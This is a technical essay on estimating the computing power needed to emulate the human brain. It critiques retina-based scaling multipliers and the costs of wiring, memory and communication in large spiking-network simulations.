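Moravec changed his mind about the scaling basis more than once. His first retina-style estimate covered only the visual system and used the thickness of the tissue. Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, assumed that the visual cortex was 1,000 times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation on an image. At ten images a second, this made 10,000 operations per second, each on a million-pixel image. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI research at the time, took 160 seconds over one such operation, so human vision was worth 1.6 million PDP-10s. (He then took off a factor of about ten, because a computer need not apply every operation to every part of the picture.)

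In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec says that in the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina to the whole brain by neuron count, which gave 10 trillion operations per second. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and the total rose to 100 trillion.

Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, objected to the new basis in a comment published with Moravec's 1998 essay. He thought volumes of retina and brain can't be compared, because the tissues have different structures and constraints. The retina has to be flat, which lengthens the distances between its cells, while the cortex seems to be a dense three-dimensional network that may have much more computing power. He preferred to count neurons, and estimated that the brain is equivalent to 1,000 to 10,000 retinas.

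Sandberg then concluded that Moravec's 100 million MIPS might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. His own ratio implies the opposite. Multiplying 1,000 MIPS by 1,000 to 10,000 gives 1 to 10 million MIPS, so Moravec's figure would be 10 to 100 times too large. (The upper ratio also assumes 10^12 neurons in the brain, which Carlsmith thinks is too many.)

Sandberg also made a higher estimate that did not use the retina. He grouped the cortex's 30 billion cells into about 10^8 columns of around 100 neurons and assumed that each column connects to 1% of the others, which makes 10^14 links. At 100 spikes per second on each link and one instruction per spike, the cortex needs 10^16 instructions per second, or 10 billion MIPS. A single neuron's average rate is far below 100 spikes per second, but a column's 100 neurons could together produce that rate by each firing about once a second.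 Sandberg's two methods give totals that differ by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and Moravec's total lies between them.

Moravec replied that volume or mass is "a far better extrapolator than neuron count". Evolution can produce two small neurons as easily as one neuron twice the size, since both options require the same materials and energy. It should therefore maximize useful computation per unit of volume, regardless of the number of cells. He added that one neuron with 10,000 synapses might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 synapses each.

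He wasn't sure which way the retina would bias the result. Vision matters so much, and the retina has to be so thin, that evolution may have packed more computation into it than into average brain tissue. In that case, his estimate for the brain is too high. But the rest of the brain doesn't have to be transparent, so evolution may have found better designs there, in which case the estimate is too low.

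### Testing the two arguments

The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement, is a good test of whether to scale by neuron count. It has about 69 billion neurons, or 80% of the brain's total, according to Carlsmith, but only about 10% of its mass and less than 10% of its energy use. That is around 450 million neurons per gram, compared with 13 million per gram in the rest of the brain. Despite having about 35 times as many neurons, a gram of cerebellum uses no more energy than a gram of other brain tissue. Moravec seems to be right that the burden on the animal follows mass much more closely than the number of cells.

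Scaling by neurons would also assign four-fifths of the brain's computing to the cerebellum. That's hard to believe, partly because most of its neurons have comparatively few synapses. A few people are born without a cerebellum. Some reportedly show only mild effects on intelligence, though others have serious problems with movement or thinking.

But the second half of Moravec's argument doesn't follow from the first. Two tissues can place the same burden on the animal per gram and still do different amounts of computing. Evolution should add tissue wherever the next gram helps the animal most, and a gram of long fibres that only carry signals may help as much as a gram of tissue that transforms them. Lennie puts the volume of the cortex at 475 cm³, less than a third of the brain's 1,500 cm³, and much of the rest is fibre. Scaling by volume assumes that all of this tissue does as much computing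 per cubic centimetre as the retina.

It's also unclear whether the retina is unusually dense in computation. Neuron density supports Moravec's view that it is, since a 0.2 g retina would have about 500 million neurons per gram, similar to the cerebellum and far more than the rest of the brain. But a billion synapses in 200 mm³ is only 5 million per cubic millimetre, compared with 700 million in human cortex. Even using Moravec's much smaller figure for the retina's volume, the cortex has 14 times as many synapses per unit volume. So Sandberg was right that the tissues are too different to compare by volume alone. That difference also counts against his own choice, because a cortical neuron with thousands of synapses is a poor match for a retinal neuron with about ten.

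Moravec's example of the 50 small neurons suggests a compromise between counting neurons and counting synapses. He thought the large neuron might be worth as much as the whole group. Counting neurons would give it a fiftieth of the group's value, while counting synapses would give it four times the group's value (10,000 against 2,500). If his guess is roughly right, synapses are the better measure of the two but overvalue large neurons somewhat, though he didn't draw this conclusion himself. *Ripples and Puddles*, another of his essays, justifies the extrapolation on the grounds that all the brain's neurons seem to work about as hard as those in the visual system. Taken literally, that is an argument for counting neurons.

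In his interview with Open Philanthropy, Meister was sympathetic to scaling up from the retina to get an upper limit. He said there is nothing particularly simplistic about the retina, which probably has a hundred cell types and uses nearly every chemical messenger known in the brain. But this doesn't settle which unit to scale by, and the limit depends on that choice. For example, if other tissue needs no more computing per synapse than the retina, it could still need 100 times more per neuron.

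Moravec thought that chess supported his multiplier of 100,000. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so at chess Deep Blue was equivalent to an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, or 1/30 of Moravec's figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. But a multiplier of 10,000 would have made the efficiency about 1/3, and nobody has an independent figure that would rule this out. Even a multiplier of 1,000, which would make Deep Blue three times as powerful as a brain, is possible if searching millions of positions is a wasteful way to play.

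### Matching the multiplier to the price

The scaling basis should be the quantity that, if doubled, would double the computing the program needs. Choosing it this way is more useful than looking for the best measure of how much computing a piece of tissue does, as Moravec and Sandberg both did. Different programs for the same retina can therefore need different multipliers.

Two estimates in Merkle (1989), *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, show how much a mismatch can matter. Merkle estimated that imitating the retina takes 10^10 additions per second, since each of its million output cells needs about 100 additions 100 times a second. He multiplied this by 100 to 10,000, based on neuron count, and got 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second for the brain. He also counted synapses directly. At 10 impulses per second, 10^15 synapses perform 10^16 operations per second,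 which is at least 100 times more.

The choice of multiplier can explain the whole gap. If the retina has a billion synapses, 10^10 additions per second is 10 per synapse, the same rate Merkle assumed for the brain. Scaling by synapses then means multiplying by a million, which gives 10^16 and eliminates the gap. Merkle instead suggested that the gap was unsurprising because an addition is a higher-level operation than a synapse's response to an impulse.

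Scaling by the number of synapses gives the wrong answer if synapses in the two tissues are active at different rates. Multiplying Sarpeshkar's estimate of 1.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for the retina by the ratio of brain synapses to retinal synapses gives about 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the brain. This assumes that brain synapses need updating 12 times a second, the rate he assumed for the retina. A program that computes only when spikes arrive would update them 0.1 to 1 times a second, so the estimate is 12 to 120 times too high for such a program.

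If a program's computation is measured per synapse event, it should therefore be scaled by the number of synapse events. (Many cells in the retina release their chemicals continuously instead of firing spikes, so for them an "event" has to mean one update by the program.) The brain has 10^13 to 10^15 events per second and the retina has 1.2 × 10^10, so the multiplier is about 800 to 80,000. At one FLOP per event, the total is again 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s. This is the same as the low estimate from counting synapse events across the whole brain, because the retina contributes only the number of FLOPs per event.

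The top of Carlsmith's range, 10^20 FLOP/s, comes from a worse mismatch. He multiplied the computing needed for the primate network by the highest ratio of brain synapses to retinal synapses. Spread over a billion retinal synapses, the network's computing comes to 100,000 FLOP/s per synapse. Brain synapses receive 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, so applying the same figure to them implies 100,000 to a million FLOP per spike, compared with 100 in Carlsmith's own high estimate. The network doesn't justify this, because it doesn't model the retina's synapses at all. It would need just as much computing if the retina had twice as many synapses and produced the same output.

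That estimate scales with the number of cells whose spikes the program has to predict, because Carlsmith assigned 10^8 FLOP/s to each of the million ganglion cells. If imitating the brain required predicting every neuron's spikes, the multiplier would be 86 billion divided by a million, or 86,000, and the total would be about 9 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The neuron row in Carlsmith's table gives only 10^17 to 10^18 because it divides the computing power among all the neurons in the retina, including the great majority whose activity the network never predicts.

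The mouse-cortex network from the previous section, at 2 × 10^8 FLOP/s per neuron, would give a total of about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s without using the retina. Both totals are based on the assumptions that compute per neuron stays the same at full scale and that every neuron's spikes must be reproduced. Compute per neuron will fall if more cells can share the early layers, and an imitation that only has to get the behaviour right could skip most of the spikes.

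Moravec's own program is the hardest to match with a multiplier, because the computing it needs depends on the number of edges and motions it detects, and nobody knows how many comparable operations the rest of the brain performs. In his 1978 version, Moravec at least tried to count them, by assuming that the visual cortex is a stack of layers that each perform one operation. Without such a count, mass or energy is probably the best substitute, since evolution would tend to remove tissue whose work didn't justify the mass and energy it used. With a multiplier of 8,000, Moravec's billion instructions per second becomes about 10^13 for the whole brain, a tenth of his published figure.

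A mismatched basis can also distort the scaling exponent. Suppose the computing a program needs is exactly proportional to the number of synapses, but someone plots it against neurons. From the retina to the brain, neurons increase about 1,000 times and synapses 100,000 to a million times, so the computing seems to grow as the number of neurons to the power 1.7 to 2.

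## What a separate region leaves out

Scaling up from the retina, even with a well-matched multiplier, treats the brain as thousands of retinas side by side. The rest of the brain has denser connections, more recurrence and more capacity to learn than the retina, as well as many uncatalogued cell types. Carlsmith lists these differences but doesn't think they all imply more computing per neuron, per synapse or per gram. Some require the program to do more arithmetic, while others make a working program harder to find but not necessarily slower to run.

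Baccus answered "maybe" when Open Philanthropy asked him whether a cortical neuron takes about as much computing to model as a retinal one. He expects the cortex to do many of the same things as the retina, such as adjusting to changes in the statistics of its input. Chichilnisky told Open Philanthropy that he saw no reason to expect some types of neuron to be radically simple and others radically complicated. Both men study the retina, and Chichilnisky volunteered that this biases him towards thinking the retina is a good guide.

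### Counting the connections

The retina has about 10 synapses per cell and the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron, so a program that does some arithmetic for every synapse needs 100 to 1,000 times as much arithmetic per neuron in the brain as per cell in the retina. This is why the table of multipliers gives such different results for neurons and synapses. Scaling by neurons leaves this factor out, but applying it after scaling by synapses would count it twice.

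If the neuron count leaves out the retina's light-sensitive cells, the retina has a billion synapses among 20 million neurons, or 50 each, and the brain has only 20 to 200 times as many per neuron. The gap is wider for the cortex alone, since Lennie's figures for the human cortex imply about 17,500 synapses per neuron. That fits Baccus's remark that a cortical neuron can have tens of thousands of inputs. The cerebellum's sparsely connected neurons lower the average for the whole brain.

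Denser connections raise the arithmetic per neuron but not per synapse. Baccus said adding another connection to a model is easy. He was less sure that researchers could train a model with so many connections as successfully as they train the retina networks.

Cortical neurons may also do more with their inputs than add them up. Bartlett Mel of the University of Southern California has argued that each branch receiving a neuron's inputs combines its own signals before passing a result to the cell body. Baccus recalled an estimate of about five such units per neuron. Five extra sums would add little computation for a neuron with thousands of synapses. Only the 2020 network, which needed 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to reproduce a single cortical neuron, suggests that the branches might do far more.

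### Feedback and timing

Baccus thought recurrence might be the trickiest difference. A model with no feedback does well on the retina, but regions of the cortex send each other a lot of feedback. This feedback might produce oscillations in which the exact time a neuron fires matters, perhaps to within a millisecond. His network averages activity over 10 milliseconds, so it would miss such details.

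A recurrent connection needs the same multiplication and addition as a forward one. In the primate retina network, the connections that carry information from one time step to the next account for only about 9% of the arithmetic. Finer timing can require much more arithmetic, depending on the network's design. The salamander network takes in the last 0.4 seconds of film as 40 separate moments. With 1-millisecond steps, it would have to process 400 moments and do so ten times as often, so its first layer would need about 100 times as much arithmetic, or nearly 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s. The primate network already works in steps of less than a millisecond but needs only about 10^8 FLOP/s, partly because it keeps a running summary of the past instead of processing the same film again.

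Finer timing adds almost no computation to a program that computes only when spikes arrive, because the number of spikes stays the same and the program only records the time of each one more precisely. Baccus expected that even if timing turned out to matter, modellers could track it without simulating the chemistry and electricity of each cell.

Recurrence probably also raises the accuracy a model needs. If a model of the retina gets a spike wrong, the error passes down the optic nerve and doesn't feed back into the model. In a loop, the same error becomes part of the model's next input and may grow. Nobody has worked out how much extra computing the added accuracy would take, but the need for it is a good reason to treat computing estimates from the retina networks as low for the cortex.

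### Learning

The retina networks' weights are fixed after training, while the brain keeps learning. Chichilnisky thought the brain is probably much more plastic than the retina, meaning that experience changes it more, but that the difference is one of degree. He expected plasticity only where it gives an animal some advantage, because it takes a lot of resources to build into a circuit and makes malfunctions more likely.

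Learning raises the arithmetic per synapse, and the amount depends on the rule. Carlsmith collected these estimates:

- Hebbian rules, which strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity on both sides of it, need perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update.
- Gradient descent, the usual way to train artificial networks, needs about as much computing to adjust the weights as to run the network, so the total doubles. Three of the experts he interviewed favoured estimates in this range.
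- A more elaborate model, in which each synapse has several variables that change at different speeds, might need 2 to 30 times as much as a network with one number per synapse.
- Second-order methods, which also use the curvature of the error, need computing that grows faster than the network itself.

Only second-order learning methods would raise the scaling exponent above 1. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, thought it extremely implausible that the brain uses such a method, given its physiology. The other learning rules multiply the estimate by a constant that doesn't depend on the brain's size.

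Growing new connections adds very little to the computing needed. In adult mice, 3% to 5% of the tiny outgrowths that carry synapses disappeared and formed over two weeks. If human brains change at a similar rate, and each synapse receives a spike every ten seconds, synapses receive more than two million spikes for each such change. A program could spend thousands of operations on each change without noticeably raising the total.

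The uncatalogued cell types mainly make the model harder to work out. Chichilnisky said that differences between types matter a lot in the retina and that researchers are now finding the same in the cortex. Building a program with 1,000 types of neuron takes more measurements than building one with ten, but it can run just as fast if the types are similarly complicated.

### Why the work doesn't grow with the square of size

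Cortical neurons have many connections, but only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs of neurons in the brain are linked. Even 10^15 synapses link at most one pair in seven million, and 10^14 synapses link only one in 74 million. Doubling the number of neurons therefore need not quadruple the work, as it would if every neuron were linked to every other.

The work does grow with the square of size in very small circuits. According to van Albada, Helias and Diesmann (2015), in *Scalability of Asynchronous Networks Is Limited by One-to-One Mapping between Effective Connectivity*, a patch of cortex with about 100,000 neurons is the smallest that can contain most of its neurons' synapses at realistic densities. Each neuron in the patch receives input from about one in ten of the others, or around 10,000 neurons. A model of 1,000 neurons with the same density has only 100 inputs per neuron and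 100,000 synapses in total. The full patch has 100 times as many neurons as this model and 10,000 times as many synapses, so the exponent is 2. Past that size, each neuron already has most of its inputs, so adding neurons adds synapses roughly in proportion. An exponent measured on models smaller than a few cubic millimetres of human cortex would therefore be far too high for a whole brain.

The number of synapses per neuron can also vary between species. *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter* (2005) notes that the number of synapses per cubic millimetre is about the same in different mammals, while the number of neurons per cubic millimetre falls as brains get larger. Together, these observations imply that synapses per neuron grow as the square root of the number of neurons. A brain with eight times the volume would have four times as many neurons, each with twice as many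 synapses. The computing power needed by a program that does its arithmetic at synapses would then grow as the number of neurons to the power 1.5.

Later counts suggest that this rule doesn't hold for primates. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* (2013) reports that the volume of the cortex grows as the number of its neurons to the power 1.65 in rodents but only 0.97 in primates. If synapse density is constant, a tenfold increase in cortical neurons comes with about 4.5 times as many synapses per neuron in rodents, but about the same number per neuron in primates. Because humans are primates, an estimator could scale up from a monkey's cortex by neuron count with little error. The factor of 100 to 1,000 for the retina comes from comparing two different kinds of tissue, so it doesn't measure how the computing power needed grows with size.

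### How wiring grows with brain size

The brain's grey matter contains cell bodies and local connections, and its white matter contains the long fibres that link distant areas. Zhang and Sejnowski (2000), in *A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter*, compared the two in mammals from the pygmy shrew to the elephant. White matter grew as grey matter to the power 1.23, the best-known exponent in this area, so an animal with ten times as much grey matter had about 17 times as much white matter.

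They explained the exponent by geometry. Suppose that each square millimetre of cortex sends out the same number of long fibres, and that the fibres lengthen in proportion to the width of the brain, which grows as the cube root of volume. If the cortex were equally thick in every species, its area would be proportional to its volume, so the number of fibres would be too. White matter would then grow as

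volume × volume^(1/3) = volume^(4/3)

Larger brains have a slightly thicker cortex, so they have less cortical area per unit of volume. This lowers the exponent from 1.33 to about 1.23.

Zhang and Sejnowski's figure is the wrong scaling exponent for computing, and using it would make a retina-based estimate up to 14 times higher. In their derivation, the number of fibres grows slightly more slowly than the grey matter, and white matter outpaces grey matter only because each fibre gets longer. To simulate a longer fibre, a program stores a longer delay and delivers the spike later, but it does no more arithmetic. Length does matter for moving data between processors, but FLOP/s doesn't measure that.

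The law is also less universal than the title suggests. Bush and Allman (2003), in *The Scaling of White Matter to Gray Matter in Cerebellum and Neocortex*, measured 45 species and found exponents of 1.28 for the cortex and 1.13 for the cerebellum. *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species* (2019) compares several groups of mammals and concludes that no single rule covers them all. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity*, which covers 14 primate species from galagos to humans, reports that white matter still grows faster than grey matter as primate brains get larger.

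Larger brains also seem to rely more on local connections. In the cortex, the chance that two places are linked falls exponentially with distance. *Structural Attributes and Principles of the Neocortical Connectome in the Marmoset Monkey* (2021) compares the rate of this decline in mice, marmosets and macaques. By its fitted line, a brain with 1,000 times as much grey matter, and so about ten times as wide, would have connections only about five times as long. Three species are too few to support a confident extrapolation to humans. But the result agrees with the −0.16 rule in the model of human cortex mentioned earlier, under which the number of neurons with long-range connections grows only as the total number to the power 0.84.

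Rent's rule, which comes from chip design, describes something closer to what an estimator needs: how many connections a piece of a network has with everything outside it. *Evolution of Brains and Computers* gives it as

C = k × N^p

where N is the number of components in the piece, C is the number of connections that cross its boundary, k is the average number of connections per component, and p is the Rent exponent, which lies between 0 and 1. If each component in a three-dimensional grid connected only to its neighbours, p would be 2/3, because the connections would cross only at the surface of the piece.

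In *Efficient Physical Embedding of Topologically Complex Information Processing Networks in Brains*, Bassett, Greenfield and colleagues (2010) tested the rule on the worm *C. elegans*, a computer chip and two maps of the human brain. They split each network into halves, quarters and so on, cutting as few connections as possible, and counted the cuts. The exponent was 0.77 for the worm and 0.73 for the chip. For the human brain, it was 0.75 on a map of 104 regions and 0.78 on a map of 1,000. When they instead drew 5,000 boxes at random places, the exponents for the two human maps were 0.83 and 0.78. These exponents also predicted fairly well how white matter grows with grey matter across mammals.

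With an exponent of 0.78, a piece ten times larger has only about six times as many outside connections, so a larger starting region leaves out fewer connections per neuron. If the pieces have a fixed size, each has roughly the same number of outside connections however large the brain is. Doubling the number of pieces therefore doubles the connections between them, so the missing connections multiply the estimate by a constant and leave its exponent at 1.

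That constant is probably small for a piece of cortex. If most of the synapses onto the neurons in a patch of 100,000 come from inside the patch, including the rest would less than double the arithmetic. This estimate relies more on the counts by van Albada and colleagues than on Rent's rule, because the components in the human maps are whole regions, not neurons. Bassett and colleagues also inferred the connections in the smaller map from how the sizes of regions vary together across 259 people.

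### Why a small model is not a miniature brain

Counting connections shows how much arithmetic a large network needs, but not whether it will behave like a small one. Modellers often lack the computer memory or time to simulate a full circuit, so they build one with fewer neurons or synapses and adjust it to compensate. Van Albada and colleagues studied what such adjustments can preserve. They point out that replacing some of a circuit's own feedback with outside input also shrinks the circuit, so any model of an isolated patch of cortex is a scaled-down model.

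Suppose each neuron has K inputs from inside the network, each with weight J. The strength of the network's feedback depends on J × K. The inputs also fluctuate at random, and the variance of these fluctuations depends on J² × K. A modeller who removes half the inputs can strengthen the rest, but no single weight restores both quantities:

| Inputs per neuron | Weight of each input | Feedback (J × K) | Variance of inputs from inside (J² × K) |
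|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Half | 2 | 1 | 2 |

A common choice is to raise the weights to 1.41 and make up the rest with a constant outside input. This can keep the neurons' average activity the same, but it changes the correlations between them, meaning how much they tend to fire together and at what delay. In the simplest case, a single group of neurons that are either on or off, part of the correlation fades with a time constant of

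τ ÷ (1 − W)

where τ is the neuron's own time constant and W, the effective connectivity, is J × K times the neuron's sensitivity to its input. If τ is 10 milliseconds and W is −4, this part of the correlation fades over 2 milliseconds. Cutting the feedback to 0.71 of its strength lengthens that to about 2.6 milliseconds. Each value of W gives a different pattern over time, so the only way to keep the correlations is to keep W. Van Albada and colleagues proved that the same is true of networks with several groups of neurons, apart from special cases such as some highly symmetrical ones.

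Doubling the weights does keep the feedback, but it also doubles the variance from inside the network. To compensate, the modeller has to make the outside input steadier, which works only until the outside input has no variance left to remove. The smallest share of inputs that a neuron can keep is therefore

inside variance ÷ (inside variance + outside variance)

In one example, the limit was 73% of the original inputs. In a model of a patch of cortex with 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses, it was about 90%. Networks with noisier outside input can shrink further, and two of the examples kept nearly the same correlations with half their inputs. If the outside input is constant, any reduction changes either the average activity or the correlations.

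The effect can be large. When van Albada and colleagues enlarged a network from 10,000 neurons to 50,000 and adjusted the weights to keep the variance the same, its activity changed from steady to strongly oscillating. This didn't happen when they adjusted the weights to keep the feedback the same. They say modellers need to check results from a shrunken network against one near its natural size, though they don't claim that every model has a minimum valid size.

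The same researchers found a problem in the other direction. Physicists often simplify a large system by treating it as infinite, but *Limits to the scalability of cortical network models* (2015) argues that brain networks are often too small for this. In one example, correlations that arise inside the network, which would vanish in an infinite one, remain the main kind up to about 100 million neurons, and many real brain networks have only 100,000 to 10 million. *Exact analysis of the subthreshold variability for conductance-based neuronal models* (2023) says it is still unclear how neurons in such noisy and varied networks come to fire together at all, and suggests that the networks' finite size may be enough to explain it.

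None of this changes the arithmetic per synapse, since a stronger weight is just a different number in the same multiplication. But it does limit how much computing can be saved by giving each simulated neuron fewer, stronger synapses. This limit applies mainly to emulation, because an imitation that produces the right behaviour by other means doesn't have to reproduce the brain's correlations.

Markus Diesmann, one of the three researchers, now leads a project at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany to simulate networks the size of the human cortex. Tangermann quotes him in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* as saying that large networks can do "qualitatively different things" from small ones. The switch from steady activity to oscillations is one such difference, but it is a change in activity, and nobody has shown that size alone gives a simulated network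 new abilities. Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex cautions in the same article that running a simulation as large as a brain does not amount to simulating the brain.

If Diesmann is right, the computing power needed to run a brain-sized network could still be proportional to its size, but developing one would take more. Researchers would need the full-sized machine for many of their experiments as well as for the final run, because they couldn't find the mistakes in a small version and then enlarge it once.

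## Adding the cost of moving and storing data

All the totals so far include only arithmetic, on the assumption that memory and communication can keep up. That assumption is fairly safe for a retina, because the whole program fits on one chip. A program for the whole brain has to run on thousands of chips, which must store data for hundreds of trillions of synapses and send one another information about spikes.

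A simulation of part of a macaque's cortex shows how misleading FLOP/s can be. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of 32 visual areas, with 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses, that ran on one V100 graphics chip (GPU) per area. Even if every synapse received ten spikes per second and each spike took 100 FLOP, the synapses would need only about 2.4 × 10^13 FLOP/s, less than 1% of the theoretical peak of 32 V100s. The simulation still ran about 15 times slower than real time.

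Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues (2014) report in *Spiking network simulation code for petascale computers* that NEST, a widely used program for simulating networks of spiking neurons, needs only about 10 floating-point operations per time step to update a simple neuron. Most of the program's operations fetch data from scattered places in memory, because each arriving spike affects a different set of synapses. When the network is spread over many computers, the spikes also have to travel between them, and Golosio and colleagues consider this communication the main bottleneck for large networks of simple neurons.

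### Counting the messages

Suppose a simulation runs on P processors, where a processor is any chip or group of chips with its own memory. Each neuron has K synapses onto other neurons, and the wiring is random, so each target is equally likely to be on any processor. The chance that a given processor holds none of the neuron's targets is (1 − 1/P)^K. When the neuron fires, its spike therefore has to reach about

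P × (1 − (1 − 1/P)^K)

processors. Each of them needs only one message, because it can pass the spike on to all the targets it holds. (The formula also counts the neuron's own processor, which makes little difference when P is large.)

In the table, each processor simulates a million neurons, each with 10,000 synapses and firing once a second. The last column is the scaling exponent between each row and the one above it.

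| Processors | Neurons | Processors each spike must reach | Messages per second | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^8 | 100 | 10^10 | |
| 1,000 | 10^9 | 1,000 | 10^12 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 10^10 | 6,321 | 6.3 × 10^13 | 1.8 |
| 100,000 | 10^11 | 9,516 | 9.5 × 10^14 | 1.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^12 | 9,950 | 10^16 | 1.0 |

Going from 100 to 1,000 processors makes the network 10 times larger but produces 100 times as many messages, because there are 10 times as many spikes and each must be sent to 10 times as many processors. The number of messages per spike eventually levels off, since a neuron with 10,000 targets never needs to send more than 10,000 messages per spike. Once the number of processors, P, is far above the number of targets per neuron, K, almost every target is on a different processor, and the total number of messages grows in proportion to the network.

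A human brain, at 86,000 processors, would be close to the fourth row. Measuring the traffic on 100 processors and assuming proportional growth would give only about a hundredth of the messages in that row. Measuring the exponent between 100 and 1,000 processors and assuming it stayed at 2 would give ten times too many. The arithmetic grows in exact proportion to the number of neurons, because the number of synapse events per neuron never changes, but the number of messages per synapse event rises from 0.01 to nearly 1.

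At 86,000 processors, each processor would receive about 9.4 billion messages per second. At 4 bytes per message, the size in Kunkel and colleagues' version of NEST, that is 38 gigabytes per second. In a cluster that Chinese researchers used for brain simulations in 2026, each computer has two network cards that can together carry 50 gigabytes per second at best. The synapse arithmetic for a million neurons comes to between 10^10 and 10^12 FLOP/s, which would keep a V100 at most 1% busy. (If neurons fire once every ten seconds, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, both the traffic and the arithmetic fall to a tenth.)

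The number of messages per spike levels off at K only if the program sends each spike just where it is needed. The 2014 version of NEST sent every spike to every processor, which discarded those it didn't need. With that method, traffic keeps growing with the square of the network's size. Kunkel and colleagues calculated the waste on a machine like Japan's K computer, with about 80,000 nodes (separate computers) that each run eight threads (parallel streams of work). A given thread would have no targets for 98.4% of neurons.

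In *Extremely Scalable Spiking Neuronal Network Simulation Code*, Jordan, Ippen and colleagues (2018) rewrote the NEST simulator to send spikes only to the nodes that need them. They compared the old and new versions on JUQUEEN, a German supercomputer, in a test of weak scaling, where the network grows in proportion to the machine. Each node always had 18,000 neurons, so perfect scaling would have kept the running time constant. Beyond about 2,000 nodes, the old version's running time rose roughly in proportion to the number of nodes, while the new version's rose only slightly. On all 28,672 nodes, the new version took less than half as long. Both versions simulated the same network with the same arithmetic, so the difference in scaling exponent came entirely from the program.

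### What local wiring saves

Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that random wiring is the worst case. *Supercomputers Ready for Use as Discovery Machines for Neuroscience*, which describes an earlier version of NEST, suggests that simulations of larger networks could use the brain's hierarchical organization to limit how many nodes have to communicate.

About half of a cortical neuron's connections come from its neighbourhood, and the rest come from remote areas. Putting neighbouring neurons on the same processor reduces the number of processors each spike must reach by at most about half. The reduction is negligible when the number of processors, P, is well below the number of targets per neuron, K. For example, if half of each neuron's 10,000 targets are on its own processor and the other half are scattered at random, a spike must reach about 990 processors out of 1,000, 3,900 out of 10,000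 or 4,900 out of 100,000.

Traffic would fall much more if the distant targets were clustered. If a neuron's 5,000 distant targets were on only 100 processors, each spike would need about 100 messages, however large the machine. With 100,000 processors, that is about 1/95 of the traffic under random wiring. The brain's long fibres run to particular areas, so a real brain presumably falls between these cases. Traffic therefore depends more on how many separate places each neuron's fibres reach than on the share of its connections that are local.

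A program benefits from local wiring only if it keeps neighbouring neurons together. NEST assigns neurons to processors in turn, which gives every processor a similar mix of busy and quiet neurons but scatters neighbours across the machine. Jordan and colleagues saw no obvious way to avoid this in 2018, because any other arrangement risked giving some processors much more work than others. In the macaque simulation, Golosio and colleagues gave each area its own GPU, so only spikes between areas had to travel between GPUs.

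### Memory: the index and the synapses

When a spike arrives, a processor has to find out which of its own neurons the spike affects. If every processor receives every spike, each one needs an index covering all the neurons in the network, including those with no targets there. A simplified version of Kunkel and colleagues' memory model is

memory per processor = α × N + E

where N is the number of neurons in the whole network, α is the size of an index entry, and E is everything the processor stores for its own neurons and the synapses onto them. If each processor always has the same number of neurons, E stays about the same as the network grows, but α × N doesn't.

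Each index entry takes about a third of a byte in the 2014 version of NEST, but each of the eight threads on a node has its own index, so α is about 2.6 bytes. On the K computer, a program can use about 13.8 gigabytes of each node's memory. The index takes 2.6 gigabytes of that for a billion neurons, and at about 5 billion it fills the node, leaving no room for synapses. The index for a human brain would take about 227 gigabytes per node. Adding more nodes of the same kind wouldn't help, because each would need the same index. The total size of the index across the machine grows with the square of the network's size, as the number of messages does when every spike goes to every node.

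Jordan and colleagues got rid of the index by storing a list of each neuron's targets on the neuron's own node. When the neuron fires, its node looks up where the targets are and sends the messages there. This takes somewhat more memory per synapse, with the list using up to 8 bytes. But memory per node stayed almost constant above about 2,000 nodes, so total memory grew in proportion to the network, with an exponent of 1 instead of the index's 2.

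The rest of the memory, E, is mostly synapses. Kunkel and colleagues reduced the storage for one synapse from 48 bytes to 16, or to 24 if the synapse learns. They also had to deal with a memory overhead that becomes large only on big machines. NEST groups the synapses that a neuron makes onto neurons on the same processor, and each group takes some extra memory. Hundreds of synapses share a group on a small machine, but on a very large one nearly every synapse is alone in its group. In the older version, the group then took at least twice as much memory as the synapse itself. The memory per synapse measured on a laptop would therefore have been too low for a supercomputer. As with messages, the increase stops once almost all of a neuron's targets are on different processors.

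Jordan and colleagues estimate that the human cortex has 10^14 synapses. Storing two 8-byte numbers for each synapse takes 1.6 petabytes (1.6 million gigabytes). If the whole brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, storing 16 to 24 bytes for each takes 1.6 to 24 petabytes.

Some simulators avoid storing every synapse. Golosio and colleagues mention GeNN, which can run millions of neurons on a single GPU because it regenerates connections as needed. This uses less memory but more arithmetic, and it works when the wiring follows a statistical rule. It wouldn't work for an emulation of a particular brain, because no simple rule could regenerate the changes that learning has made to each synapse.

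### Waiting for messages

A machine with enough memory and bandwidth can still be too slow, because messages take time to arrive. Processors running NEST work separately for a short interval, then stop and exchange spikes. The interval can be as long as the shortest delay in the network between one neuron's spike and its effect on another, because spikes fired during that interval can't affect neurons on other processors until it ends. In Jordan and colleagues' benchmark, the shortest delay is 1.5 milliseconds, so the processors exchange spikes about 670 times per simulated second. A shortest delay of 0.1 milliseconds would require 10,000 exchanges.

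Adding processors reduces the work each one does between exchanges of data but doesn't make messages arrive sooner. Jordan and colleagues reached this limit in a test of strong scaling, running a fixed network of 1.15 million neurons on more and more nodes. The simulation sped up until they reached 8,192 nodes, when each node had only about 140 neurons and a second of activity still took 16 seconds to simulate. Further nodes brought no improvement, mainly because of communication, so more FLOP/s of the same kind could not have brought the network up to real time.

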